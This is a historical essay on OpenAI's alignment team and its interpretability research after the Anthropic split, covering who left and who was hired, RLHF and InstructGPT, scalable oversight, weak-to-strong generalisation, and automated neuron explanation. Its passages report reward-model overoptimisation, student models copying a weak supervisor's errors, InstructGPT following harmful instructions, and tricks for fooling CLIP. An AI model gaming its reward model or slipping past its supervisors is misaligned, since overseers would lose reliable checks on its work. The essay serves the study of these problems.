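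Leike was the most important outside hire. Another early one was William Saunders, who worked on the alignment team from 2021. Writing as William_S in a forum post, he says that he began on scalable oversight, methods that help people judge AI work too long or difficult to judge unaided. OpenAI later promoted him to manage four people, and he resigned in February 2024. OpenAI also took people on temporarily. In 2022, Scott Aaronson, who studies computational complexity (how hard problems are for computers), announced in *OpenAI!* that he was taking a year's leave from the University of Texas to think about the theory of AI safety with Leike, Schulman and Sutskever. He cheerfully admitted that he did not know what his field could contribute.

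In *Gods and Demons*, Karen Hao writes that many of the recruits who "restocked" OpenAI's safety faction came from a growing AI safety community, which was also supplying Anthropic. Much of that community overlapped with effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good and had come to rank runaway AI among the worst dangers facing humanity. The movement's donors gave more than $100 million to AI safety research in both 2021 and 2022, up from an average of less than half that over the previous seven years. Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy and a fund set up by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. Posts on online forums urged members to take jobs at the big AI laboratories, especially those that seemed to need watching from the inside.

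OpenAI could pay its own salaries, so the donations would have helped it indirectly, by drawing more people into the field. Christiano had complained in 2020 that there were too few. Anthropic had promised not to recruit OpenAI's staff for a year, but it could still compete for newcomers. A larger pool of them made it easier for both companies to grow at once.

Hao does not say how many of OpenAI's recruits came this way, but there is considerable evidence that the channel existed. Christiano posted his job advertisement on one of these forums and later told the same audience that OpenAI still seemed a good place for applied alignment work. Hilton closed his post by recommending the company to people who wanted to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably final. In the 80,000 Hours interview, the host, Rob Wiblin, told Leike he hoped it would bring in "lots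 of great applications". Hilton's impression was that only a minority of OpenAI's staff had joined mainly to reduce existential risk from AI, but that this motive was more common among safety staff.

The community was less important to Leike's plans by 2023. OpenAI's August 2022 description of its approach to alignment, which dmm (2022) copied to a blog, ended with a general call for research engineers and research scientists. A year later, Leike wanted to hire at least ten more people before the end of 2023. They needed to understand language models and be able to build and debug experiments, but they did not need a doctorate or any background in alignment. He thought inexperience in alignment might even help, since newcomers would see the problems differently. There were far more good machine-learning engineers than alignment specialists, so this was a sensible way to grow quickly. It also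 made new staff less likely to arrive with firm views about when OpenAI ought to slow down.

### Hilton and Lempel

Hilton wrote his post partly to correct some outsiders' belief that most of OpenAI's alignment researchers had left for Anthropic. Altman and Murati had read a draft, which is a reason for some caution. But they had not removed everything unwelcome, since Hilton still wrote in the published version that most interpretability research had stopped after the split and that most researchers worked on making models more capable.

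His correction relied on the figures for Reflection, where four of seven members were still at OpenAI and none were at Anthropic. One reader called this true but misleading in the comments on Hilton's post. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, had a similar objection. As he understood it, many people who had joined OpenAI out of concern about safety worked in other jobs there, including engineering, and a good number of them left because they no longer expected to get much safety research done without Dario Amodei. Habryka had heard that Amodei took two of the four best engineers with him. He stressed that he might be wrong about all of it.

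Howie Lempel, of 80,000 Hours, then posted a list of people relevant to safety who had left. He accepted Hilton's numbers but argued that the result might differ if one weighted people by seniority and included those who had kept the company's attention on safety from outside the alignment team. Christiano, who led the team, had left, and so had Daniela Amodei, who had overseen the safety and policy teams. Dario Amodei had also left. He had led AI safety work before his promotion and had helped write the summarisation paper that Hilton used to identify the team's members. Lempel also noted that Holden Karnofsky was no longer on the board, though Helen Toner had since joined.

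Lempel's list includes all eleven people in the table of leavers. It also includes Danny Hernandez, from the policy team, and Kamal Ndousse, a researcher, which brings the number who went to Anthropic to thirteen. This matches the top of the range in Hagey's account, although Lempel was writing twenty months after the split and does not say when Hernandez and Ndousse left.

Hilton's main claim holds up. None of the thirteen was a member of Reflection. Even counting the interpretability group, the Amodeis and the other safety researchers, it is very unlikely that most of the people working on alignment went to Anthropic, because several of Olah's former colleagues also stayed. Still, losing three of seven people in twenty months is a lot for a small team, wherever they went.

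Several entries on Lempel's list need qualifying. Daniela Amodei led safety and policy only from May to December 2020, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's former head of super AI alignment Jan Leike joins Anthropic*, so she had little time to shape those teams from that post. Tom Henighan belonged to a safety team but is better known for his work on scaling laws, and Ben Mann took part in safety working groups alongside his main work of building GPT-3. Lempel also named three people OpenAI had hired who cared about alignment: Leike, Richard Ngo and Daniel Kokotajlo, the last two on the policy side. He warned that he had not searched for new hires as carefully as for leavers, so his list makes the net loss look worse than it was.

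His main point holds despite these corrections. Nearly all the people who had managed OpenAI's safety work, or had the rank to defend it, left, and Hilton's figures could not show that. A former employee added in the same thread that safety-minded staff had opposed several decisions that sped up AI development, and that this was "ultimately related to many departures". Some other critics were more concerned about OpenAI's approach than its staff numbers. They thought that testing methods on existing models would miss the dangers that appear only in more powerful ones, so extra staff doing the same work would not have reassured them.

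Hilton quickly added a line to his post saying that the figures for Reflection did not give a complete picture of the split. In December 2023, after leaving OpenAI, he wrote that he regretted mentioning Anthropic. He had meant to say that OpenAI had kept its capacity for alignment research. In May 2024 he still stood by his factual points but was less sure what OpenAI's leaders had believed or cared about. He also disclosed that month that he had until recently been under an OpenAI non-disparagement agreement, which may have affected his wording in December. By March 2026 he had added a warning that OpenAI and its leaders had "a strong tendency to make misleading statements".

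### Rank and trust

OpenAI filled Christiano's post within months and had more alignment researchers by August 2022 than before the split. It took longer to find anyone with Dario Amodei's standing, and Leike had the expertise but not the rank. For at least a year after the split, no executive as senior as Amodei had been is known to have spent as much time on safety as Sutskever was spending by mid-2022.

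Ilya Sutskever shifted his focus to alignment, and in July 2023 he and Jan Leike became joint leaders of the Superalignment team. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then. Leike said on the AXRP podcast that this was certainly the largest single investment anyone had made in alignment. On paper, Leike had more backing than Paul Christiano had received at OpenAI.

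Christiano had argued in 2021 that an alignment team is useful partly because it builds up "social capital" before it is needed. He thought AI developers might well fail to align a dangerous system simply by doing a poor job under pressure, even if the problem was not very hard. When a launch is close, colleagues are more likely to listen to a team they already know and trust. A new leader has to earn that trust again, however good his research is. Christiano's reasons for leaving also show how one group of departures can lead to others, since a researcher whose closest colleagues have left loses much of what made the job worthwhile.

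Some of the people who rebuilt OpenAI's safety staff later lost faith in its leaders. *Articles about recent OpenAI departures*, a 2024 forum thread, quotes Kokotajlo, one of the hires on Lempel's list, as saying that he had joined with "substantial hope" that OpenAI would behave more responsibly as it got closer to AGI. He "gradually lost trust" and quit. Fortune (2024) reported that Leike resigned in May 2024 and said he had been disagreeing with the leadership about the company's core priorities for quite some time. His complaint suggests that he had little say over those priorities, despite having twenty researchers and the promise of a large amount of computing power. He now leads a team at Anthropic.

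Christiano returned in September 2026, when OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, appointed him to its board and to the board's Safety and Security Committee. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) notes that the committee has authority over safety practices at the for-profit company, authority he didn't have when he ran a team of seven.

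## What the new alignment team worked on

Jan Leike's team kept most of Paul Christiano's agenda, though Christiano took his more theoretical work with him when he left. For the next three years the team kept improving RLHF and looking for ways to supervise AI on tasks that people can't easily judge. Jeff Wu is an author of every OpenAI alignment paper described below, from September 2020 to December 2023. The biggest change was that OpenAI now had customers, and the team began training the models those customers used. By 2022 the team had also adopted a plan to get AI systems to do alignment research.

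### What Christiano left behind

Christiano wanted to train AI systems on human judgments of their behavior. He expected the simple version of this to fail eventually, because people can't judge a plan or a proof they don't understand. At OpenAI he worked on two remedies. In *iterated amplification*, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives those to an AI model and combines the answers. A new model learns to give the combined answer directly, and the person then uses that model to help with harder questions. In *debate*, two models argue opposite sides in front of a human judge, who may catch a false claim more easily when an equally capable opponent is attacking it. Dario Amodei co-wrote early papers on both.

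Both remedies require a model to learn from human judgments. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), a defence of his work, Christiano recalled that before 2017 most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to thought this was impractical. He worked on RLHF partly to prove them wrong, so that people would start on the harder problems that came after it. Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him to use real people's feedback from the start instead of simulating it.

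By the time of the split, RLHF worked well on at least one task. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise posts from the discussion site Reddit. They collected 64,832 comparisons from labellers, paid contractors who chose the better of two summaries each time. The smaller RLHF model had 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and 61 percent of the time labellers preferred its summaries to those the posters had written themselves. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43 percent. Some of the improvement came from the RLHF models writing longer summaries, but correcting for length lowered their scores by only about 5 percent.

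In the same experiments, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of models to maximise the reward model's score more and more aggressively. At first labellers liked the summaries better. With further optimisation, they liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually higher scores went with worse summaries. A reward model only approximates human preferences from a limited number of examples, and enough optimisation will produce outputs that the reward model overrates. RLHF therefore needs some limit on this optimisation.

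### InstructGPT

Some members of Reflection had started preparing RLHF for OpenAI's products before Christiano left, and Ryan Lowe came to lead that effort. In January 2022, OpenAI said it had made significant progress on aligning its models (Kahn, 2022, *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*). That March, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the method and the resulting models, called InstructGPT.

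GPT-3 was trained to predict the next word, which is different from doing what a user asks. When the researchers asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece, InstructGPT wrote one, but GPT-3 produced three more writing exercises, since one exercise often follows another on the web.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, after a screening test that measured, among other things, how well they could spot harmful text. The contractors first wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The researchers then showed the contractors four to nine model-generated answers to the same prompt, asked them to rank the answers, and trained a reward model to predict the rankings. The fine-tuned GPT-3 then answered new prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement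 learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely.

| Stage | What the labellers supplied | Training prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Written answers | About 13,000 |
| Reward model | Rankings of four to nine answers | 33,000 |
| Reinforcement learning | Nothing (the reward model did the scoring) | 31,000 |

Most of the prompts came from customers who had tried early versions of InstructGPT on OpenAI's test page. Ranking used the labellers' time efficiently, because one ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons.

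The reward model takes a prompt *x* and an answer *y* and returns a single number, *r*(*x*, *y*). Training turns differences between these numbers into probabilities. If a labeller preferred the answer *y<sub>w</sub>* to the answer *y<sub>l</sub>*, the loss for that pair, which training tries to make small, is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \text{where } \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

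If the reward model gives the preferred answer a score of 2.0 and the other a score of 1.0, the difference is 1.0. σ(1.0) is about 0.73, so the model predicts a 73 percent chance that a labeller will prefer the first answer. The loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the labeller had preferred the other answer, the loss would have been about 1.31, and training would have corrected the model more strongly. Only the difference matters, so scores of 12.0 and 11.0 would give the same loss. For each prompt, the researchers averaged the loss over all the pairs in the ranking.

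In the last stage, the main model learns to maximise

$$E\left[r(x,y)-\beta \log\frac{\pi^{\mathrm{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\, E_{\text{web text}}\left[\log \pi^{\mathrm{RL}}(x)\right]$$

Here π<sup>RL</sup>(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model now gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, and π<sup>SFT</sup>(*y* | *x*) is the same probability at the end of the imitation stage. The term with β, which the team took from the summarisation work, penalises the model for making an answer more likely than it was at that stage. If training has made an answer twice as likely, the logarithm is about 0.69 and the reward falls by 0.69β; if it has made the answer a hundred times as likely, the reward falls by 4.6β. The model can still move a long way from where it started, but only for answers that the reward model scores much higher.

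The γ term rewards the model for still predicting ordinary web text well. The researchers added it because RLHF had made GPT-3 worse at several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. They called this decline an "alignment tax" and worried that developers would skip alignment if it made their models less capable. The γ term reversed most of the decline, and worked better than increasing the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

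Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers 85 percent of the time, or 71 percent if GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. On tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT made things up in 21 percent of cases, against 41 percent for GPT-3. Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2 percent of the computing used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that spending more on alignment was then a better investment than training larger models, at least for OpenAI's customers.

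The comparison might have been unfair to GPT-3, since most of the test prompts came from people who had chosen to use InstructGPT. The researchers repeated it with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3 and got much the same result. New labellers who had produced none of the training data also preferred InstructGPT about as often as the original labellers did. The main finding is therefore fairly solid, though it only concerns which outputs people prefer.

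InstructGPT still made simple mistakes. When the researchers asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the largest model offered several theories. Asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that this was impossible to predict accurately. The researchers had told labellers to reward answers that acknowledged uncertainty, and they suspected that the reward model had learned to score hedged answers higher. The model also performed worse when a prompt contained several conditions.

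Ouyang and colleagues considered it a more serious fault that InstructGPT usually followed instructions even when this could cause harm. When told to be respectful, it produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction it was no better than GPT-3, and when told to be toxic it was much worse. InstructGPT followed harmful instructions partly because the team had chosen to have labellers put helpfulness to the user first during training. In the final evaluation, labellers put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which the researchers said was what they really cared about.

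InstructGPT learned the preferences of a small group of people. Most of the labellers were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. They followed instructions the researchers had written, and they agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. To save money, the team had most comparisons judged by only one labeller each. The customers who supplied the prompts had come mostly from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees and their contacts. Ouyang and colleagues disclosed this and did not claim that these were the right people to ask.

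A year after the split, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic were still helping each other with alignment papers. InstructGPT's researchers judged their models by whether they were helpful, honest and harmless, a framework from a 2021 Anthropic paper whose first author was Amanda Askell and whose other authors included Tom Henighan, Nicholas Joseph and Ben Mann. Mann and Jared Kaplan, also at Anthropic, gave feedback on the InstructGPT draft.

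### Summaries of novels and written criticism

RLHF assumes a labeller can recognise a good answer, but a person who hasn't read a novel can't tell whether a summary of it is accurate, and reading the novel takes many hours. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) used book summarisation as a small, harmless version of the problem of supervising AI on work too difficult for people to check. Christiano and Leike both managed the team during the project, which ran through the change of leadership.

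The method was a simplified form of amplification. A program cut each book into short passages, and a version of GPT-3 summarised them one at a time. It then summarised groups of those summaries, repeating the process until it had one summary of the whole book. At each level, labellers compared a summary only with the short text it was based on, and the model learned from their comparisons as in ordinary RLHF. Wu and colleagues estimated that each training example would have cost more than 50 times as much if people had needed to read whole books. A reader who doubted a claim in the final summary could often trace it to the passage it came from.

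Wu and colleagues tested the model on the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, which were too recent for GPT-3 to have seen. Two labellers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's on a scale from 1 to 7. Just over 5 percent of the best model's summaries got a 6 and over 15 percent got a 5, scores that human summaries sometimes got too. On average, though, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones, and many read like lists of events.

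Some of the failures came from splitting the task up. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes it clear that he wants a dance, but the model saw only a short passage and reported a marriage proposal. A detail in a mystery novel may look trivial until the last chapter, by which time the model has already left it out of its summaries. Mistakes in the lower-level summaries also accumulated in the higher-level ones. Training the model on every level worked no better than training it on an early portion of each book, and the last large model the team trained on every level was noticeably worse than the one before.

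Christiano had expected debate and methods of splitting up tasks to start giving interesting results with a mid-sized version of GPT-3. In the comments on his 2023 post, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he wrote that he had been wrong by "about 2 orders of magnitude". Leike's team therefore inherited a programme whose most ambitious parts were not yet practical, though Christiano's mistake about timing doesn't show that the methods fail with stronger models.

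The next project, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), trained language models to answer questions about a text and to help labellers by pointing out flaws in the answers. In one example, the text was a story about a king called Steve who does all the work himself. The answer was that the story is set in a medieval kingdom, and a good criticism was that it is set in the video game Minecraft.

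Saunders and colleagues asked labellers to find as many flaws as they could in short summaries, with no time limit. Labellers who saw eight criticisms from the model, which they could use or edit, found about 50 percent more flaws than those working alone. They found at least one flaw in 78 percent of the summaries written by the same model, compared with 54 percent for labellers working alone, and gave those summaries lower ratings.

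A labeller might produce more criticisms with the model's help simply by accepting its bad suggestions. To test this, the researchers had people write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Labellers found the planted flaw 27 percent of the time without help and 45 percent of the time with it. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 71 percent of the assisted criticisms valid, compared with 73 percent of the unassisted ones, so the extra criticisms were about as good as the rest. This is the team's best evidence that a model can help people catch what someone is trying to hide from them, although labellers with help still missed more than half of the planted flaws.

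Larger models gave more useful criticism, even though their own answers were harder to fault. But the models could often tell that an answer was poor without being able to explain what was wrong with it, and Saunders and colleagues saw no clear sign that this gap closed as models grew. The gap matters more for safety than the average quality of the criticism, because a supervisor depends on the model to explain the problems it can detect.

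### Weak supervisors and strong students

Even with a good assistant, people may eventually have to supervise systems whose work they can barely follow. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) on the Superalignment team looked for a way to study this problem before such systems existed. In their experiments, a small, weak model stood in for the human supervisor and a much larger one for the smarter system.

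They first trained the weak model on correct answers, so that it became fairly good at a task. It then labelled new examples, with plenty of mistakes, and the strong model trained on those labels. For comparison, they also trained a copy of the strong model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do with perfect supervision. They measured success by the "performance gap recovered":

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student's score}-\text{weak supervisor's score}}{\text{score with perfect supervision}-\text{weak supervisor's score}}$$

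If the supervisor scores 60, the student 75 and the perfectly supervised model 90, the student has recovered half of the gap. A student that only copied its supervisor, mistakes included, would recover none of it. The researchers hoped for more because a large model already learned a lot in its original training and may need the labels only to work out which task to do.

On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when supervised by a model of roughly GPT-2's ability. GPT-2, from 2019, could barely stay on topic for a page. When the researchers changed the training to reward GPT-4 for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the supervisor's, it recovered nearly 80 percent. On chess puzzles, using several models of increasing size, each supervising the next, improved the results.

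The students did much worse at reward modelling, where they had to predict which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer. They usually recovered only about 10 percent of the gap, and almost never more than 20 percent, even when the supervisor was not much weaker. This test was the closest to OpenAI's practice, since RLHF relies on a reward model to represent human judgment. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably work poorly on systems much smarter than people, and that none of their methods was ready to use.

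Burns and colleagues pointed out two reasons the real problem may also be harder than their experiment. Future models will have been trained on a great deal of text about how people think, so they may imitate human errors much more easily than GPT-4 imitated a small model's. GPT-4's training data also already contained good human answers to questions like those in the tests, whereas nobody has written superhuman answers for a future model to learn from.

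Burns and colleagues also connected the experiment to Christiano's work after he left OpenAI. At the Alignment Research Center, Christiano studied how to get a model to report what it knows when it might instead say what a human would say. He and his colleagues treated this mostly as a theoretical problem, and Burns and colleagues found a way to run experiments on a similar one. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it learned to copy the supervisor's mistakes, which was the failure Christiano had described.

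Later theory supports that reading. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives mathematical limits on how well the student can do, which come mainly from the weak supervisor and the goal the student trains on. The supervisor has to be reasonably accurate, because the method can get more out of a mediocre supervisor but can't make up for a bad one. The supervisor's confidence also has to match how often it is right, and the student should stop training before it fits the bad labels too closely. Experiments with language models supported these findings.

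### Getting AI to do the research

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), by Leike, John Schulman and Wu, explained how these projects fitted together. People would train AI with their feedback, as with InstructGPT, and AI would help people evaluate harder work, as with the book summaries. Eventually AI would do alignment research itself, which was the largest addition to the work Christiano had left behind.

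The three researchers knew of no alignment method that would keep working however capable AI became, and thought one would be very hard to find. They proposed building a system that could do alignment research better and faster than people, and having it work out how to align its successors. Human researchers would spend more and more of their time reviewing its work. The system would need human-level ability only in the relevant fields, so it might be easier to align than one that was better than people at everything. Language models seemed a good starting point because they had learned a lot about human values from their training text and did not, by default, pursue goals of their own.

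Leike told AXRP in July 2023 that the work fell into two groups. The first was ordinary machine-learning engineering, such as coding experiments, running them and looking at the results. He expected the whole AI industry to automate that. His own team would concentrate on automating the rest, which included choosing the experiments and working out how to make progress on a problem that experts still disagreed about. He wanted AI to take over 99 or even 99.9 percent of the tasks, because a researcher who has to do only one task in a hundred can get through up to a hundred times as much. AI models now do a good deal of the engineering. Their ability to choose a research direction is harder to test, since people may disagree for years about whether a direction was good.

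Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, objected that an AI system that can solve alignment has to be creative, able to plan, and very good at thinking about how AI goes wrong, which sounds dangerous. If OpenAI could already make such a system trustworthy, it might have little left to solve. Leike answered that the order in which models gain abilities is an empirical question. He proposed giving the system small, separate tasks, such as reading a paper and suggesting the next experiment, and having people judge each suggestion right away. The system would then never have to pursue a goal over months. This might make it less capable, but an in-house research assistant doesn't have to compete with anyone's products.

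Leike's answer seems reasonable for the early stages. It depends on the claim in the 2022 plan that reviewing alignment research is much easier than producing it. The team's own evidence for that claim was thin. In the experiments with planted flaws, labellers working alone had missed nearly three in four, in summaries no longer than a paragraph, and a research proposal is far harder to check. OpenAI admitted in the plan that the least capable model able to help might already be too dangerous to use without proper alignment, in which case the company would get little help from its own systems. It also admitted that it was "underinvested" in interpretability.

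Other critics worried about how the company would use an AI system that could do research. Most practical alignment research looks a lot like ordinary machine-learning research, and Leike had acknowledged in March 2022 that a system able to contribute to alignment might arrive when AI development was already becoming automated. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes him on this, calls his response to it confusing, and predicts that "product incentives" would lead companies to speed up all of their research with such tools.

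Leike told Filan that if AI helped alignment and the rest of AI research equally, alignment would gain more because far fewer people worked on it. That's true if each field gets the same number of automated researchers, since a thousand of them would transform a field of a few hundred people but make less difference to one of many thousands. But if AI makes everyone ten times as productive, the larger field keeps the same relative lead. Automated researchers also need computing power, which a company can use for products instead. The argument therefore depends on how a company's leaders allocate computing power, which an alignment team doesn't control.

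### Was RLHF good for safety?

RLHF was the team's most successful work and its most controversial. OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, and within a few months of ChatGPT's release, Microsoft and Google were openly competing over chatbots. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one critic argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. The critic also argued that ChatGPT had set off an arms race and sped up AI as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have. If so, people who had worked on RLHF to make AI safer had helped cause the acceleration they feared.

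Christiano disagreed. He thought OpenAI could have got a very similar chatbot by training a model to imitate good conversations. In his view, ChatGPT took off because it was easy for the public to use and because people hadn't noticed how much language models had improved. He also thought someone else would have developed RLHF before long. He believed Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and that Schulman would have come up with RLHF or something equally good. The critic replied that Schulman cared about safety too, and might have avoided RLHF if someone had made a forceful case against it.

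Christiano and the critic were closer on the numbers than they first appeared. The critic estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so an extra $10 billion increased it by 2 to 5 percent, which Christiano found plausible. Christiano guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks, while the critic guessed eight to sixteen. Nobody can measure either delay, and both guesses cover all of ChatGPT, of which RLHF was only a part.

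The InstructGPT experiments provide some evidence on whether imitation would have worked as well. Labellers preferred the full RLHF model about 73 percent of the time to a model of the same size that had only learned to imitate them. That is a larger difference than Christiano's comments suggest, although it doesn't show how many people would have used a slightly worse chatbot. The critic returned to the thread after Microsoft's Bing chatbot misbehaved in public, and argued that this showed what a company gets without RLHF. That argument adds little because it relied on another forum user's guess about how Microsoft had trained the chatbot.

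Another complaint was that RLHF hides problems, because it teaches a model to avoid outputs that look bad to people, and a harmful output that looks fine can get through. Christiano answered that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or with deliberately weak supervision, to study such failures. He also argued that a company whose model behaves badly will use RLHF to fix it anyway, whether or not safety researchers have helped to develop the method. His answer is a good one for researchers who look for these failures, but less reassuring about a company with a launch date, where managers may see a polite model and not investigate much further.

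Christiano thought only some improvements to RLHF counted as progress on alignment, and he wanted researchers to explain which important failure their work would help to prevent. By that standard, InstructGPT was a sensible first step, because researchers could not study RLHF's harder failures until a basic version existed. The work on novels and criticism dealt directly with one of those failures.

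He thought the case was stronger against safety-minded researchers who had helped train large language models in the first place. At OpenAI, those were mainly Dario Amodei and the colleagues who had built GPT-3 with him.

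## What happened to interpretability research

In 2020, OpenAI had a team of interpretability researchers under Chris Olah. Olah left for Anthropic, and within twenty months most of the colleagues who stayed had moved to other work. OpenAI published little more on the subject before 2023. In August 2022, it called itself "underinvested" in interpretability and asked research scientists to apply. A mostly new group started again in 2023 with different methods.

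### Olah's team

Olah's group was the Clarity team. His 2020 conference talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, lists four other members: Nick Cammarata, Gabriel Goh, Michael Petrov and Ludwig Schubert. Shan Carter, who had been at OpenAI in March 2020, still worked with them from outside.

OpenAI's interpretability team wanted to reverse engineer neural networks, much as a programmer might work out what software does without its source code. A network is made up of artificial neurons, which fire more or less strongly depending on the input. Numbers called weights set how strongly one neuron affects another. The team worked out what individual neurons responded to, then studied the weights between the ones they understood. They called a set of neurons and the connections between them a *circuit*. Most of their work was on InceptionV1, an image-recognition network with about 10,000 neurons.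 By 2020 they understood about 3,000 of those neurons quite well.

One neuron in InceptionV1 seemed to respond to dogs' heads, but it might have been responding only to snouts or the texture of fur. To find out, researchers used a computer to adjust an image step by step until the neuron fired as strongly as possible. The resulting picture had a snout, eyes and fur in roughly the right arrangement, which suggested that the neuron responded to whole heads.

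*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) described a more demanding test on curve detectors, neurons that respond to a curved edge at a particular angle. The weights from a simpler curve detector into one of these neurons are strongly positive along the curve, so a person can read the algorithm from the weights. The team wrote a small program that set the weights of hundreds of neurons from scratch, using only what they believed they had learned. The handmade curve detectors behaved much like the trained ones, which would be unlikely if the team had badly misunderstood how the trained ones worked.

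Many neurons were harder to understand because they responded to seemingly unrelated things. One fired for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, a researcher has 25 possible relationships to untangle. Olah and colleagues hoped either to "unfold" such networks into features with one meaning each, or to train networks that never mixed meanings. OpenAI tried both ideas years later, after Olah had left.

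The method was also very slow. The team had spent thousands of hours on individual neurons in a network that was tiny compared with GPT-3, and Olah told his audience that nobody yet understood any non-trivial neural network.

### Who stayed, and what they published

Olah seems to have been the only member of the team who went straight to Anthropic. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., March 2021) still listed Goh, Cammarata and Petrov at OpenAI. It gave no affiliation for Schubert, so he may have left OpenAI too.

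The team's name stayed in use for at least a few months. Axios' *Seeing like an AI* (2021) called Goh OpenAI's lead researcher on the CLARITY project, and Fortune (2021) said he led the team interpreting CLIP, the model in the new paper. But in the August 2022 post defending OpenAI's alignment work, Jacob Hilton wrote that most of Olah's former colleagues still at the company no longer worked on interpretability. Nobody has published when or why the team stopped working as a unit. OpenAI may have reassigned its members, or they may have lost interest after their leader left.

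The March 2021 paper was the old team's work. Goh made the central discovery and led the research, while Olah mentored each member of the team and wrote one of the sections. The paper was about CLIP, a model OpenAI had announced that January, which could recognise images and match them with text. The researchers found neurons in CLIP that responded to the same idea in several forms. One fired for a photograph of a spider, an image of the word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. In 2005, neuroscientists had recorded a similar neuron in a person, which responded to photographs and sketches of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name.

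This also gave people an easy way to fool CLIP. A "finance" neuron responded to both piggy banks and the characters "$$$", and the researchers got CLIP to classify a dog as a piggy bank by making that neuron fire. Photographs of handwritten words often fooled it too. OpenAI also reported more troubling associations, including a Middle East neuron that was linked to terrorism and another neuron that fired for both dark-skinned people and gorillas.

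This work was useful for safety because ordinary accuracy tests could easily have missed those associations, and OpenAI expected such research to help it decide whether to release larger versions of CLIP. Studying single neurons had limits, though. CLIP could often recognise that a photo came from San Francisco, but the researchers never found a neuron for San Francisco.

The old team also finished some of its work on InceptionV1. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) explained the handmade curve detectors in full. Distill, the online journal that published the series, lists three more articles after that one and announced others that it never published.

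### Two quiet years

OpenAI does not appear to have published another major interpretability paper until May 2023. In December 2021, researchers at Anthropic published their first paper applying the circuits approach to transformers, the kind of network behind GPT-3. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied how a small network can represent more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several of them, which would explain neurons with mixed meanings. Olah's team had already suggested this explanation in 2020, while still at OpenAI. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) was written by a team that included Olah, Carter, Amanda Askell, Nicholas Joseph and Tom Henighan, who had all worked at OpenAI.

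A lack of papers is weak evidence by itself, because papers lag behind the work, as the CLIP study shows, and a company can study its models without telling anyone. But OpenAI's alignment leaders also called the area underinvested, and Hilton, who was defending the company, agreed that most of the research had stopped. The contribution notes to the May 2023 paper credit Leo Gao and Jeff Wu with building OpenAI's "initial core internal infrastructure for doing interpretability". They probably would not have needed to build it if a team had been actively studying GPT-3 all along.

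### Getting GPT-4 to explain neurons

OpenAI's return to interpretability research began with *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, by Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023). Olah's team had relied on people to inspect neurons, which is impractical for a model with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. The new group used GPT-4 instead, as a first attempt at OpenAI's plan to automate alignment research.

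GPT-4 received passages of text split into tokens (words or parts of words), each with a number showing how strongly a neuron had fired on it. It then wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responded to. Next, GPT-4 simulated the neuron by predicting, from only the explanation and some text, how strongly it would fire on each token. The explanation's score measured how closely the predictions rose and fell with the neuron's real activity, and a perfect match scored 1.

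OpenAI used GPT-4 to write explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. Just over 1,000 of them, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8. The vast majority scored poorly, and OpenAI said that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. The method worked worse on larger models, and people still wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did.

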